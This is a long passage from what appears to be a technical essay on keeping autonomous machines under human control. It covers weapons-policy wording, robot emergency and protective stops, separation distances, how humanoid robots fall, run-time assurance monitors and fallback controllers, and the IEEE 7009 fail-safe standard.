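Requiring only "appropriate" human judgement can make sense when there is little time to act. A missile flying at 300 metres per second that a ship detects 6 kilometres away will arrive in 20 seconds. The crew could lose much of that time if they had to identify and approve each target, so a captain who switches the ship's guns to automatic on the open sea may well have exercised appropriate judgement. But the same word could also cover a munition that circles over a town for hours and attacks any vehicle matching a stored profile. Its owner can argue that the commander exercised judgement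 by launching it, and an inspector with only the word "appropriate" to go on could not prove the owner wrong.

A requirement for "judgement" is easier to satisfy than one for "control". A commander can exercise judgement once, before launch, whereas control suggests being able to change what happens afterwards. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) says that humans must retain control over both weapon systems and the use of force, and calls on states to set limits on autonomy urgently. The ICRC has no armed forces, so it can adopt stricter wording more easily than a government that expects to fight.

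The group of government experts working on the subject under the convention became more specific in 2023. It said that, where necessary, states should limit the types of target a system can attack and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. The group's later drafts use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes both disputed terms, "judgement" and "control", and keeps the flexible qualifier "context-appropriate".

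The 2023 limits are the most useful part for anyone writing a rule about robots. They restrict where and for how long a weapon can operate, much as an operator can restrict a hospital robot, and they work even if the radio link fails. For example, a munition that flies at 100 kilometres per hour for at most half an hour can't attack anything more than 50 kilometres from its launch point, whatever the commander intends. An inspector can check both the speed and the flight time. But the experts gave no figures of their own, so each state can still choose a duration or an area so large that it restricts nothing.

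### The missing threshold

None of these texts states how much uncertainty or danger makes it necessary to reduce a machine's autonomy, though some recent ones refer to a threshold. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asks UN members to explore an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders did not specify those thresholds. Capability thresholds would also measure something different from the 2006 rule, since a capable robot might have better evidence of safety than a simple one.

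The UK's AI Security Institute has come closer to the 2006 wording. It wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, in a letter that Burnham cited and The Straits Times quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If the 2006 rule applied to such systems, its condition would already be met. Burnham is seeking an international agreement and new standards, but has not proposed that this lack of evidence should automatically restrict those systems.

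Vague terms make it hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone has kept a promise. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call is too weak. Critics made a similar complaint about a voluntary agreement between the White House and six AI companies, which President Trump described as "morally binding". According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky noted that the signatories left "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and proposed no way to measure them.

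There are good reasons to leave numbers out of general principles. The OECD's text has to cover both chatbots and surgical robots, and no single failure rate could suit both. Dozens of governments also tend to need wording that each can interpret for itself before they can agree. Standards committees and regulators know more about particular machines and can revise a figure when the evidence changes.

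These reasons don't justify leaving out who sets the threshold, or what happens if nobody does. The EPSRC group wanted the public to be sure "that every safeguard has been taken" before a robot goes on sale, but a robot can become less reliable afterwards through wear or a software update. A general text could require the deployer to set a threshold before the robot starts work, and to keep the robot under close restrictions until then. ISO/IEC already takes a similar approach by treating uncertain states as unsafe.

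According to McKee, a checkable answer about control includes a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. A hospital could provide all four for the robot that drives past side-room doors. At 0.5 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 0.125 metres to brake. If someone might step out 0.5 metres ahead, that leaves 0.375 metres for the robot to react, which it covers in 0.75 seconds. The hospital could therefore have a named technician measure the robot's reaction time and test the stop on the first of every month, and lower the speed limit whenever the reaction time reaches 0.75 seconds.

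## Stopping a robot, and when stopping is not safe

Stopping is the simplest way for an operator to limit a robot's autonomy. It removes all of that autonomy at once, so nobody has to work out which part is causing the trouble. But robots can have several kinds of stop, so a hospital technician who tests "the stop" every month needs to know which kind is being tested.

### Emergency stops, protective stops and pauses

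An emergency stop is for a person who sees danger. *Stop and emergency stop function*, a guide from the motor and drive maker Kollmorgen, explains that a single person triggers it by hand. It must work at all times, and people must understand instantly how to use it. The usual solution is a red button.

A protective stop doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger. For example, a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, can halt a robot when someone walks through it. A pause is an ordinary command, such as a nurse telling a delivery robot to wait while a bed goes past.

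The emergency stop is the operator's most direct control, but engineers don't rely on it as the main protection. A robot manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions* calls it a complementary measure that must not replace safeguards. If an operator takes one second to notice a problem and press the button, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels a metre before it begins to stop.

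The stops also differ in how they end. A robot can resume by itself after a pause, but after a light-curtain or emergency stop in a test cell that Siemens engineers built for a humanoid robot, someone had to clear the curtain or release the button and then confirm the restart on a screen. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, trace this requirement to the principle that a machine must not restart automatically after such a stop.

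### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. The first three columns of this table follow Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and a summary by Schneider Electric. The last two show the likely result for an arm whose brakes engage when the power goes off and for a humanoid that has to balance.

| Category | Power to the motors | Motion | Arm with brakes | Standing humanoid |
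|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Ends without control | Brakes bring it to rest | Falls |
| 1 | Cut once the robot has stopped | Slows under control | Stops, then locks | Halts, then falls unless it has got down first |
| 2 | Stays on | Slows under control | Stops, and the motors hold it | Halts and keeps balancing |

A Category 0 stop cuts power soonest, but it isn't always the fastest way to stop a machine. A machine without brakes coasts once its power is off, whereas its motors could have actively slowed it.

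According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, engineers may use stop categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, but not category 2. This makes sense for a robot arm, because category 2 leaves the motors powered and a fault could set the arm moving again. But category 2 is the only one that keeps the humanoid in the table upright.

### How much room a stop needs

A robot can also stop automatically when a person comes too close. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance between the person and the robot, and the robot slows or stops before that distance becomes too small. ISO published the method in 2016 in TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares old and new standards and shows that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots,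 incorporates that specification.

The required distance S has to cover everything that can happen before the robot is at rest:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + A

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s the time the robot takes to brake, and B its braking distance. A is an allowance for errors in measuring both positions and for how far someone can reach in before the sensors detect them.

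Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot brakes uniformly in 0.3 seconds, and the allowances come to 0.3 metres. The person covers 0.64 metres while the robot reacts and brakes. The robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. With the allowances added, the required distance is 1.19 metres. If the robot moves at 2 metres per second and needs 0.6 seconds to brake, the person covers 1.12 metres, and the robot covers 0.2 metres before braking and 0.6 metres while braking. The required distance, with the same allowances, rises to 2.22 metres.

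A robot that sometimes reacts late can need as much space as a faster one. Suppose the slower robot usually reacts in 0.1 seconds but occasionally takes 0.5 seconds because its vision software stalls. It then needs 2.23 metres, slightly more than the robot moving twice as fast. If it has only the original 1.19 metres, it must slow to about 9 centimetres per second. It is just as good at its task, but it loses nine-tenths of its speed because nobody can guarantee a quick reaction.

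Engineers therefore can't use the average reaction time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the calculation must include worst-case software times and allow for hardware faults. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard also adds safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance. Braking varies with the robot's load and speed, but these functions let engineers rely on a maximum.

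The separation needed between a robot and a person also depends on how fast the person is assumed to move. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective devices, uses 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. At that speed, a person moves 18 centimetres during the system's total reaction and stopping time of 0.23 seconds. At the standard's speed for a reaching hand, the distance would be 46 centimetres.

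Generous distances make a robot less productive because it keeps stopping. One remedy is to add a warning field around the protective field, so that the robot slows as a person approaches and stops only when they reach the protective field. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot's speed falls linearly from normal at the outer edge of the warning field to zero at the protective field, so the robot moves at half speed when someone is halfway between them. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes stop zones that surround each part of a robot arm and grow as it speeds up. These zones added 11% to production time compared with running without any safety interventions.

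Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, blame unnecessary halts partly on the assumption that people move at a constant speed. Their controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and the robot will come while the robot is stopping. This can save time when someone is already slowing down, but the result depends on measuring acceleration correctly.

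### When a stopped robot is still dangerous

The separation calculation ends when the robot is at rest, but a robot in a safe state must also not cause harm later. Even a robot bolted to the floor can cause harm after it stops. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns that a hydraulic arm can drop on a worker if a burst line releases its pressure. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 now requires a robot arm to hold a safe position when its power fails.

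When a car stops, the danger comes from other traffic. Suppose an automated car loses a sensor on a motorway and stops in its lane just beyond a bend. A driver behind, travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), first sees the car from 90 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the driver needs 120 metres to stop, and so hits the car at about 68 kilometres per hour. The automated car should usually slow down, switch on its hazard lights and drive to the hard shoulder instead. It should stop in the lane only if it can no longer steer or detect what is around it, because driving on would then be more dangerous than stopping.

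A surgical robot might be holding tissue aside or gripping a blood vessel when someone presses stop. The vessel may bleed if the jaws open, but if the arm locks, the patient's breathing can pull the tissue against an instrument that no longer gives way. Which is worse depends on the moment in the operation, so no single stop response is right throughout. A sensible design would stop all new movement, keep a gentle grip with a limit on its force, and let the surgeon open the jaws by hand. The robot would then no longer act autonomously, but it would still be holding the tissue or vessel, which requires power or a mechanism that works without it.

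### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

A humanoid that balances on two legs stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its position. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), an IEEE study group report, lists the average model on the market as 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms. A robot of that size walking at 1 metre per second has 33 joules of kinetic energy. If its centre of mass is about halfway up, falling over releases roughly 500 joules. Cutting the power to prevent a collision could therefore make the robot fall and cause a much harder one.

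Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because ordinary machine safety relies on machines being harmless without power. They studied it with a small Unitree G1 humanoid that moved cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. When someone crosses the light curtain or presses the emergency button, a safety controller sends a wireless message, and the robot is meant to stop and stay balanced.

For comparison, the team used a conventional Siemens emergency stop in which two switches cut the power. Engineers can calculate that this whole chain has a dangerous failure less than once in 100 million hours. In the humanoid, the robot's own balancing software replaces the switches, and nobody has established a failure rate for it. The team therefore did not claim that the complete system meets a safety level.

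The robot takes between 0.3 and 1 second to stop, much longer than the sensors and controller take to react. Ding and colleagues estimate that the whole chain takes about 1.1 seconds at worst, but the total is nearer 1.3 seconds if the wireless message is delayed by as much as the system tolerates. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. The robot may also be walking towards the person.

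An abrupt halt can make a walking robot fall, so braking harder isn't always a solution. A robot with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, but one in the middle of a step usually has to put its foot down first. Engineers must base the separation distance on the slower stop, since they can't control when someone will walk in.

The team also interrupted the robot's communications in 12 trials, and the robot came to a stable standstill every time. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% (the 95% upper bound).

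The category of this stop is also unclear. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but say the answer depends on whether and when the power goes off. While the robot is balancing under power, its stop looks more like category 2, which engineers are not allowed to use in an emergency. Either the rules will have to allow a powered stop for such robots, or the robots will have to get down before switching off.

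### The IEEE study group and ISO 25785-1

Prather and Keller's group examined how existing standards apply to humanoids and concluded that most assume a fixed or naturally stable base. A humanoid with its joints braked and its power off is not necessarily safe, because a locked pose can still topple. The group proposed grading robots by how they respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

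- Level 0: all power goes off immediately.
- Level 1: brakes absorb the robot's energy.
- Level 2: the robot curls up to endanger a smaller area, whatever is around it.
- Level 3: the robot examines its surroundings, then moves to a safe state as quickly and safely as it can. A sublevel covers robots that keep enough power in their joints to do this after losing their main supply.
- Level 4: the robot always moves in such a way that a failure would not endanger anyone nearby, for example by keeping to poses from which it would fall away from people.

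A higher level isn't always safer. Level 3 depends on the robot's perception, which may be what has failed, while a robot at Level 2 can curl up even if it can't see. Level 4 is attractive because it prepares for the failure, but a robot between two people may have no safe direction to fall.

The group also considered how far people should stay from a robot. In one illustration, the zone around a robot has a radius equal to its height, adjusted for how it is moving. For the average humanoid, the radius is 1.63 metres even when it stands still, so nobody could safely pass one in the middle of a corridor 2.5 metres wide. The group did not recommend this exact rule, but it shows how much less useful a humanoid is if people can't trust its balance.

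Failures per hour, the usual measure of functional safety, are a poor measure of balance. A robot can fall with every component working if someone pushes it too hard or the floor is slippery. The group therefore wants tests of how often robots stay upright under particular pushes and loads and on particular surfaces, as well as requirements for the controllers.

ISO is developing a safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. BSI explains in its notice of the proposal that none of the standards for driverless trucks, industrial robots and personal care robots fully covers them. ZDNet Korea reports that the project was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, with publication planned for around May 2028. By June 2026 the standard had reached the committee draft stage.

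ISO describes the draft as covering industrial mobile robots, with any number of legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover a home robot such as NEO. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, although a remotely steered humanoid can fall as hard as an autonomous one.

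Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who leads the working group, says in t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen* that it wants to standardise only the results, not the methods for achieving them. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the group, describes the same aim in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) and argues that it leaves room for new control systems.

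That freedom is useful while manufacturers are still trying out very different designs. But the stability chapter of the IEEE report, which Vicentini co-wrote, says that many current safety requirements for robots are too loosely defined. A goal such as "stop safely" would be too loose as well. Compliance would be much easier to check if the standard set a maximum stopping time from any point in a step and a maximum share of stops that end in a fall.

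### What manufacturers do instead

The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot weighing 80 kilograms. Mint reports that if the robot detects a problem, such as a knee that stops responding, it first tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses straight down, which the company's founder compares to a building imploding. This endangers a much smaller area than a fall at full length, but it doesn't protect a toddler or a pet at the robot's feet, and it works only if the remaining joints can still control the collapse.

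Agility Robotics, an American company, has taken a slower approach with its warehouse robot Digit. Its technology chief told t3n that the robot needs time to reach a safe state. It could slow down gently when someone approaches, then put down its load and get onto its hands and knees before switching off. This would be a true category 1 stop, because the robot no longer needs power once it is on the ground. But a person could walk 6.4 metres if the sequence took 4 seconds, so people would have to stay well back or the robot would have to halt first and kneel later. A controlled descent is needed because the robot can fall. According to t3n, Digit suddenly collapsed onto its front at a trade fair in March 2025 and dropped what it was carrying.

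Other companies avoid the problem by using wheels. Mint reports that Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in the base of its robots to keep the centre of mass low. Wheels are poorly suited to stairs and rough ground, but in a warehouse or hospital with level floors that is often an acceptable trade-off for a robot that can safely lose power.

For now, factories protect people mainly by keeping them away from the robots. In OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO*, Agility's Peggy Johnson says all humanoids have to work in a cell that separates them from people. Many factories have this separation, but homes, where 1X sells its robot, do not. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* reports that Agility plans to offer a version in early 2027 that can work close to people, before the ISO standard is due.

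Mint describes two mishaps with humanoid robots in public that spread online in 2026. One robot danced uncontrollably at a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Manufacturers told the newspaper that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. The two cases call for different protection. Someone has time to press a stop button when a robot keeps dancing, provided that stopping it doesn't make it fall on the guests. A kick is over too quickly for that, so the child needed to be further away from the start.

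Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues that safety should not depend on an AI model's decisions, and calls for a physical emergency brake that works when the AI fails. This is good advice for a robot arm or a wheeled robot, but a two-legged robot also needs a way to stay up or get down that doesn't rely on the failed software.

The operator of a humanoid therefore needs at least two commands, one that halts the robot on its feet and one that brings it to the ground. The first is better when somebody is right beside the robot, and the second when its balance is in doubt or its battery is nearly empty. An emergency stop has to be obvious to use, and a frightened visitor can't be expected to choose between the two. The emergency stop button could make the robot halt and keep balancing, and a trained member of staff could then clear the area and command it to the ground. If the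 robot is already losing its balance, it has to start a controlled collapse without waiting for a command.

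## Automatic limits that take over from an unverified controller

Some failures happen too fast for an operator to react. A humanoid's kick takes a fraction of a second, and a robot that loses its balance can fall before an operator sends a command. Engineers can restrict such a robot automatically with run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks an unverified controller and switches to a verified one before the robot breaks a limit.

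### Handing over while recovery is still possible

The method has four parts. An unverified advanced controller, often a neural network, does the robot's job. A fallback controller does much less, perhaps only braking or following a line, but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor checks the robot's state and its next command many times a second. A switching rule determines when the monitor takes control from the advanced controller and when it gives control back.

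Suppose a delivery robot is heading for the top of a staircase at 1 metre per second. The fallback brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 0.5 metres to stop the robot. It takes 0.1 seconds to engage, which adds 0.1 metres. The monitor checks every 0.05 seconds, so the robot can travel another 0.05 metres before the next check. The monitor therefore has to hand control to the fallback as soon as it finds the robot less than 0.65 metres from the edge. If it waited until a wheel crossed the edge, it would detect the violation too late to prevent it.

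A controller's "region of attraction" is the set of states from which it is sure to bring the robot back. The monitor hands control to the fallback controller if the next command could take the robot out of the fallback's region. It should return control only when the robot is well inside that region again. Otherwise control could switch back and forth several times a second, which engineers call chattering.

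Because the guarantee depends on the monitor and the fallback, a manufacturer can update the advanced controller without collecting all the evidence again. With evidence from failure-free hours, each update may restart the count. The guarantee holds only if the advanced controller cannot bypass the monitor to command the motors.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The idea is older than today's learned controllers. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name "simplex architecture" to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha applied the architecture to aircraft and described it as using simplicity to control complexity. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers safely on critical systems and to update control software while it was running. Researchers at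 the US Air Force Research Laboratory called the idea "run time assurance" in 2013, and later work added several fallbacks at different levels of control.

ASTM, an American standards organisation, turned this research into a standard called F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems more broadly. It calls the unverified part the "complex function" and the fallback the "recovery function".

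ASTM distinguishes the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the staircase example, the edge is the bound and 0.65 metres is the threshold. Crossing the threshold is normal, but crossing the bound counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system, even if the complex function caused the crossing.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that, under the standard, the monitor, switch and recovery function need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed by itself. Run-time assurance therefore lets the designer verify simpler software instead of the complex function, but the verification must be just as rigorous.

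The aircraft also needs coverage, meaning that at every point where it is meant to operate, some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designers have to add it or forbid operation. For example, a drone whose only recovery function is to land has no coverage over a lake.

### A delivery robot with a learned controller

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested the Simplex architecture on a wheeled robot built for city streets. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path, as it might when delivering parcels along a pavement. The fallback was a simple path-following rule. Calculating the fallback's region of attraction beforehand took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the rule. In operation,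 the monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50 milliseconds between commands.

The team first injected faults in an idealised simulation by reversing the advanced controller's steering for three seconds. The robot stayed within a metre of its path in all 4,000 runs, although the monitor looked only one command ahead. Wheel slip and sensor noise made this lookahead far too short. The table gives the largest deviation from a circular path for any fallback tested.

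| How far ahead the monitor looked | Realistic simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The calculation of the region of attraction was valid for a robot whose wheels never slip, but the real robot's wheels do slip. The team compensated with a longer look-ahead, whose length they chose by experiment. The guarantee for the physical robot therefore rests partly on proof and partly on this tested safety margin.

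Jäger and colleagues then used a neural network as the advanced controller, trained to imitate recordings of a person steering the robot. With the monitor's lookahead set to 0.6 seconds, the robot completed three runs on an urban test track and stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of each run, which the team attributed to breaks in the planned path.

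The result shows that a monitor can leave a learned controller in charge nearly all the time. It is weak evidence of safety, because with no violations in three runs, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is still 63%. The fault tests are more informative about safety. At a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, two fallbacks, each used alone, kept the robot within its limit in all 86 takeovers. When the monitor could choose between them, the robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 takeovers. These failures occurred when the monitor switched directly to the faster fallback, which has a smaller region of attraction. Making a fallback more elaborate can improve performance, but it also creates new ways to fail.

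### What the monitor adds, in numbers

Suppose an advanced controller heads for a violation once in 100 hours, and the monitor misses one such case in 10,000. If the fallback always works, the rate of violations is

0.01 per hour × 0.0001 = 0.000001 per hour

or one in a million hours. A controller that nobody would certify and a good but imperfect monitor together reach the boundary of performance level d. The fallback matters just as much, though. If it fails in one takeover in 1,000, the rate rises to 0.01 × (0.0001 + 0.001), or one violation in about 91,000 hours.

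Someone also has to show that the monitor misses so few cases. By the same reasoning as for failure-free hours, this takes about 30,000 dangerous cases without a miss. In ordinary use these occur once in 100 hours, so collecting them would take about 3 million hours, as long as testing the whole robot directly. Run-time assurance saves time only because engineers can prove properties of a simple monitor or create dangerous cases deliberately. Deliberately created cases are less convincing evidence if the real ones turn out to be different.

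A monitor is also more likely to accept a dangerous action if an advanced controller keeps proposing them. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous actions. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one dangerous action is 40% after ten such proposals and 92% after 50. The number of proposals makes no difference if the monitor first works out the complete set of safe actions, without regard to what the controller proposes, and accepts only actions in that set.

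### When the controller and the monitor share a sensor

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor's misses are independent of what caused the danger. Suppose a robot drives towards a glass door, and its laser scanner's beam passes through the glass. The advanced controller receives the same measurements it would in an open corridor, so it keeps the robot moving. A monitor that uses the same scanner receives the same measurements and does not detect the door either.

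If one in 50 dangerous cases arises in this way and the monitor misses all of these, its miss rate rises from 0.01% to about 2%. Violations then occur about once every 5,000 hours, 200 times as often as before. Better monitoring software would not help, because the information is missing.

Wan and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. Take two situations that call for different decisions, such as an open corridor and a glass door. Let α be the chance that the monitor approves an unsafe action, β the chance that it fails to approve a useful one, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the observations distinguish the two situations. Then

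α + β + δ ≥ 1

For the glass door, δ is 0. A monitor that lets the robot through 99% of open corridors (β = 0.01) will let it drive at the glass at least 99% of the time (α ≥ 0.99). If an ultrasonic sensor raised δ to 0.9, the lower limit on α would drop to 0.09. A second laser scanner of the same type would leave δ at 0.

Software can share faults in the same way. *GURU* (2026), on automation in critical engineering, cites experience from nuclear power, where the main concern is faults common to every identical copy of a program, and the established defence is to use different designs. ASTM addresses faulty data with an "input manager", which checks independently measured values against each other before the monitor uses them. If a robot's wheel sensors measure 1 metre per second but its scanner detects no movement, at least one measurement is wrong or the wheels are slipping.

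### What false alarms cost

A monitor that hands over early misses fewer dangerous cases but raises more false alarms. Jäger and colleagues encountered this trade-off when their monitor estimated how sharply the path ahead curved. Using many points on the path smoothed out noise but could hide a sudden bend, so the monitor might act too late. Using few points revealed the bend but caused unnecessary takeovers.

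Even a tiny error rate adds up when a monitor makes 20 checks a second, or 72,000 an hour. If one check in 100,000 is a false alarm, there will be 72 false alarms in 100 hours, compared with one real danger. The false alarms hardly matter when the fallback hands control back after a second, as on the delivery robot. If a technician has to spend five minutes restarting the robot each time, they take up six hours of work.

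False alarms can also be dangerous. Suppose one unnecessary takeover in 100,000 causes an accident, for example because the robot brakes suddenly in front of someone pushing a bed. That would mean 7.2 accidents per million hours, compared with one violation from missed cases. Making the monitor more sensitive would then make the robot less safe.

### Restricting a robot by degrees

Restricting the robot in steps can make false alarms less disruptive. A full switch to the fallback may abandon the task, but a milder limit can keep the advanced controller running with less freedom. Each restriction suits different problems and depends on different equipment.

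| Restriction | What the robot can still do | Problem it suits | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | All its tasks, slowly | Detects people late | Speed measurement and brakes |
| Smaller area | All its tasks, in checked places | Map unreliable elsewhere | Position measurement |
| Approval before each act | What a person approves | Doubtful decisions | Communication and an informed person |
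| Return to base | Travel home | Lost connection | Navigation and enough battery |

These restrictions are easier to monitor than the controller's decisions. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that a monitor can enforce limits on an aircraft's altitude, speed, operating area or flight duration by observing only the aircraft, not the complex function. The limit must take effect outside the advanced controller, for instance in the electronics that drive the motors, because a learned model may not follow an instruction to "go slowly".

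Returning to base can be difficult. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning. If it loses its signal, it has to retrace its path without hitting the walls and land safely. They also describe a French army competition for teams of people and robots, where it is still an open question how to guarantee that a robot backtracks when communication fails, or stops and warns the operator when it can't find a way forward. These responses suit different failures, and backtracking could make matters worse if the robot's navigation has failed.

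A system can restrict a controller by degrees without mixing its commands with those of a fallback controller. Some designs mix them, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches, but Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left round a pillar and the other right, averaging their commands sends the robot straight into it. Another design, the safety filter, changes a dangerous command as little as possible. It keeps more of the robot's performance, but it can chatter near the limit, and for some robots the necessary calculation may not finish in time.

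Graded limits are a good first response when a problem develops slowly, such as a lens getting dirty. A robot also needs a full fallback, because graded limits are a poor first response when it is 0.65 metres from a staircase. Farrell and colleagues caution, however, that a badly chosen restriction may produce a system that is safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous.

### The minimal risk condition

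For automated cars, SAE's J3016 calls the last step the minimal risk condition, defined as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 3 system can depend on the driver to bring the car to that condition, but a Level 4 or 5 system must be able to do so itself.

The car might stop in its lane, leave the flow of traffic or drive back to its depot. "Minimal" means the lowest risk still attainable, so the right choice depends on what has failed and where the car is.

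Reaching a better stopping place usually requires more equipment to keep working after a fault. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps working fully after a fault, fail-degraded if it keeps working with reduced function, and fail-safe if it only reaches a safe state. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) set out to define these terms consistently for vehicles. To reach the hard shoulder, a car must be at least fail-degraded, with enough sensing, steering and power left for the manoeuvre.

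### IEEE 7009 and its unfinished companion

F3269 describes one architecture for aircraft, while IEEE 7009-2024 covers fail-safe design for all kinds of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. According to IEEE (2024), the standard establishes a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms, and is meant for developers, users and regulators.

The original project request, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), gives the reason for it. Systems that keep operating after a malfunction can harm people and the environment, so developers, installers and operators need "clear technical criteria to terminate unsuccessful or compromised operations". The 2006 rule has no such criteria.

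Wallace, the working group's chair, describes the result in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* as a framework of design requirements. The group's literature search terms, which suggest its concerns, include anomalies, detection, diagnosis, inhibition, recovery and tolerable risk. A fail-safe mechanism has to connect all of these to detect that something is wrong, block dangerous actions and bring the system to a state whose risk people accept.

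Volunteers wrote the standard for two IEEE societies, one for reliability and one for computing, as part of an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems that IEEE launched in 2016. According to the request, the project would have about 30 active participants and a draft ready for its first ballot in December 2018, but the ballot ran from November 2023 to March 2024. IEEE approved the standard that May and published it on 5 July, and anyone can download it for free.

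*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022), written while work on the standard was under way, describes two use cases that the group was considering, one from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated sector. It attributes failures to worn components, environmental stresses and inadequate models of the environment. Inadequate models also caused the delivery robot to stray 11 metres from its path when its monitor looked only one command ahead.

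The group also kept a list of published evidence to help it review drafts. The list had 263 sources in December 2022 and 322 by June 2023. A later version has 505, nearly three-quarters of them systematic reviews, but it also covers the follow-up project. Wallace warns against assuming that a listed source influenced the standard. The list shows what the group read, but not why it chose any particular requirement.

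In 2017 the project aimed to provide a way to test how safely a system fails and to certify the result "on a scale from weak to strong", with advice on improving systems that did badly. The scope of the published standard, as given by IEEE (2024), repeats the surrounding sentences but omits this aim. A hospital comparing two delivery robots therefore can't expect the standard to grade them.

Such a scale would have been very useful to buyers but hard to construct. A drone that lands when it loses its signal and a surgical robot that keeps a gentle grip both handle failure well, but there is no obvious way to rank one above the other. A scale for a single type of machine, such as the proposed levels for how humanoids respond to an emergency stop, is more realistic.

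The follow-up project, P7009.1, covers systems already in use. Its planned *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (IEEE, 2024) will define capabilities that support interventions when a system behaves anomalously, as part of an organisation's wider safety management. IEEE approved the project on 12 November 2024 and lists it as active. The 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues still described it as forthcoming, so there is no finished standard yet.

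"Anomalous" is also a narrower trigger than "not guaranteed". A robot whose map is out of date after building work may show no anomaly until it reaches a new step, so an organisation that intervened only after anomalies would act later than the 2006 rule allows.

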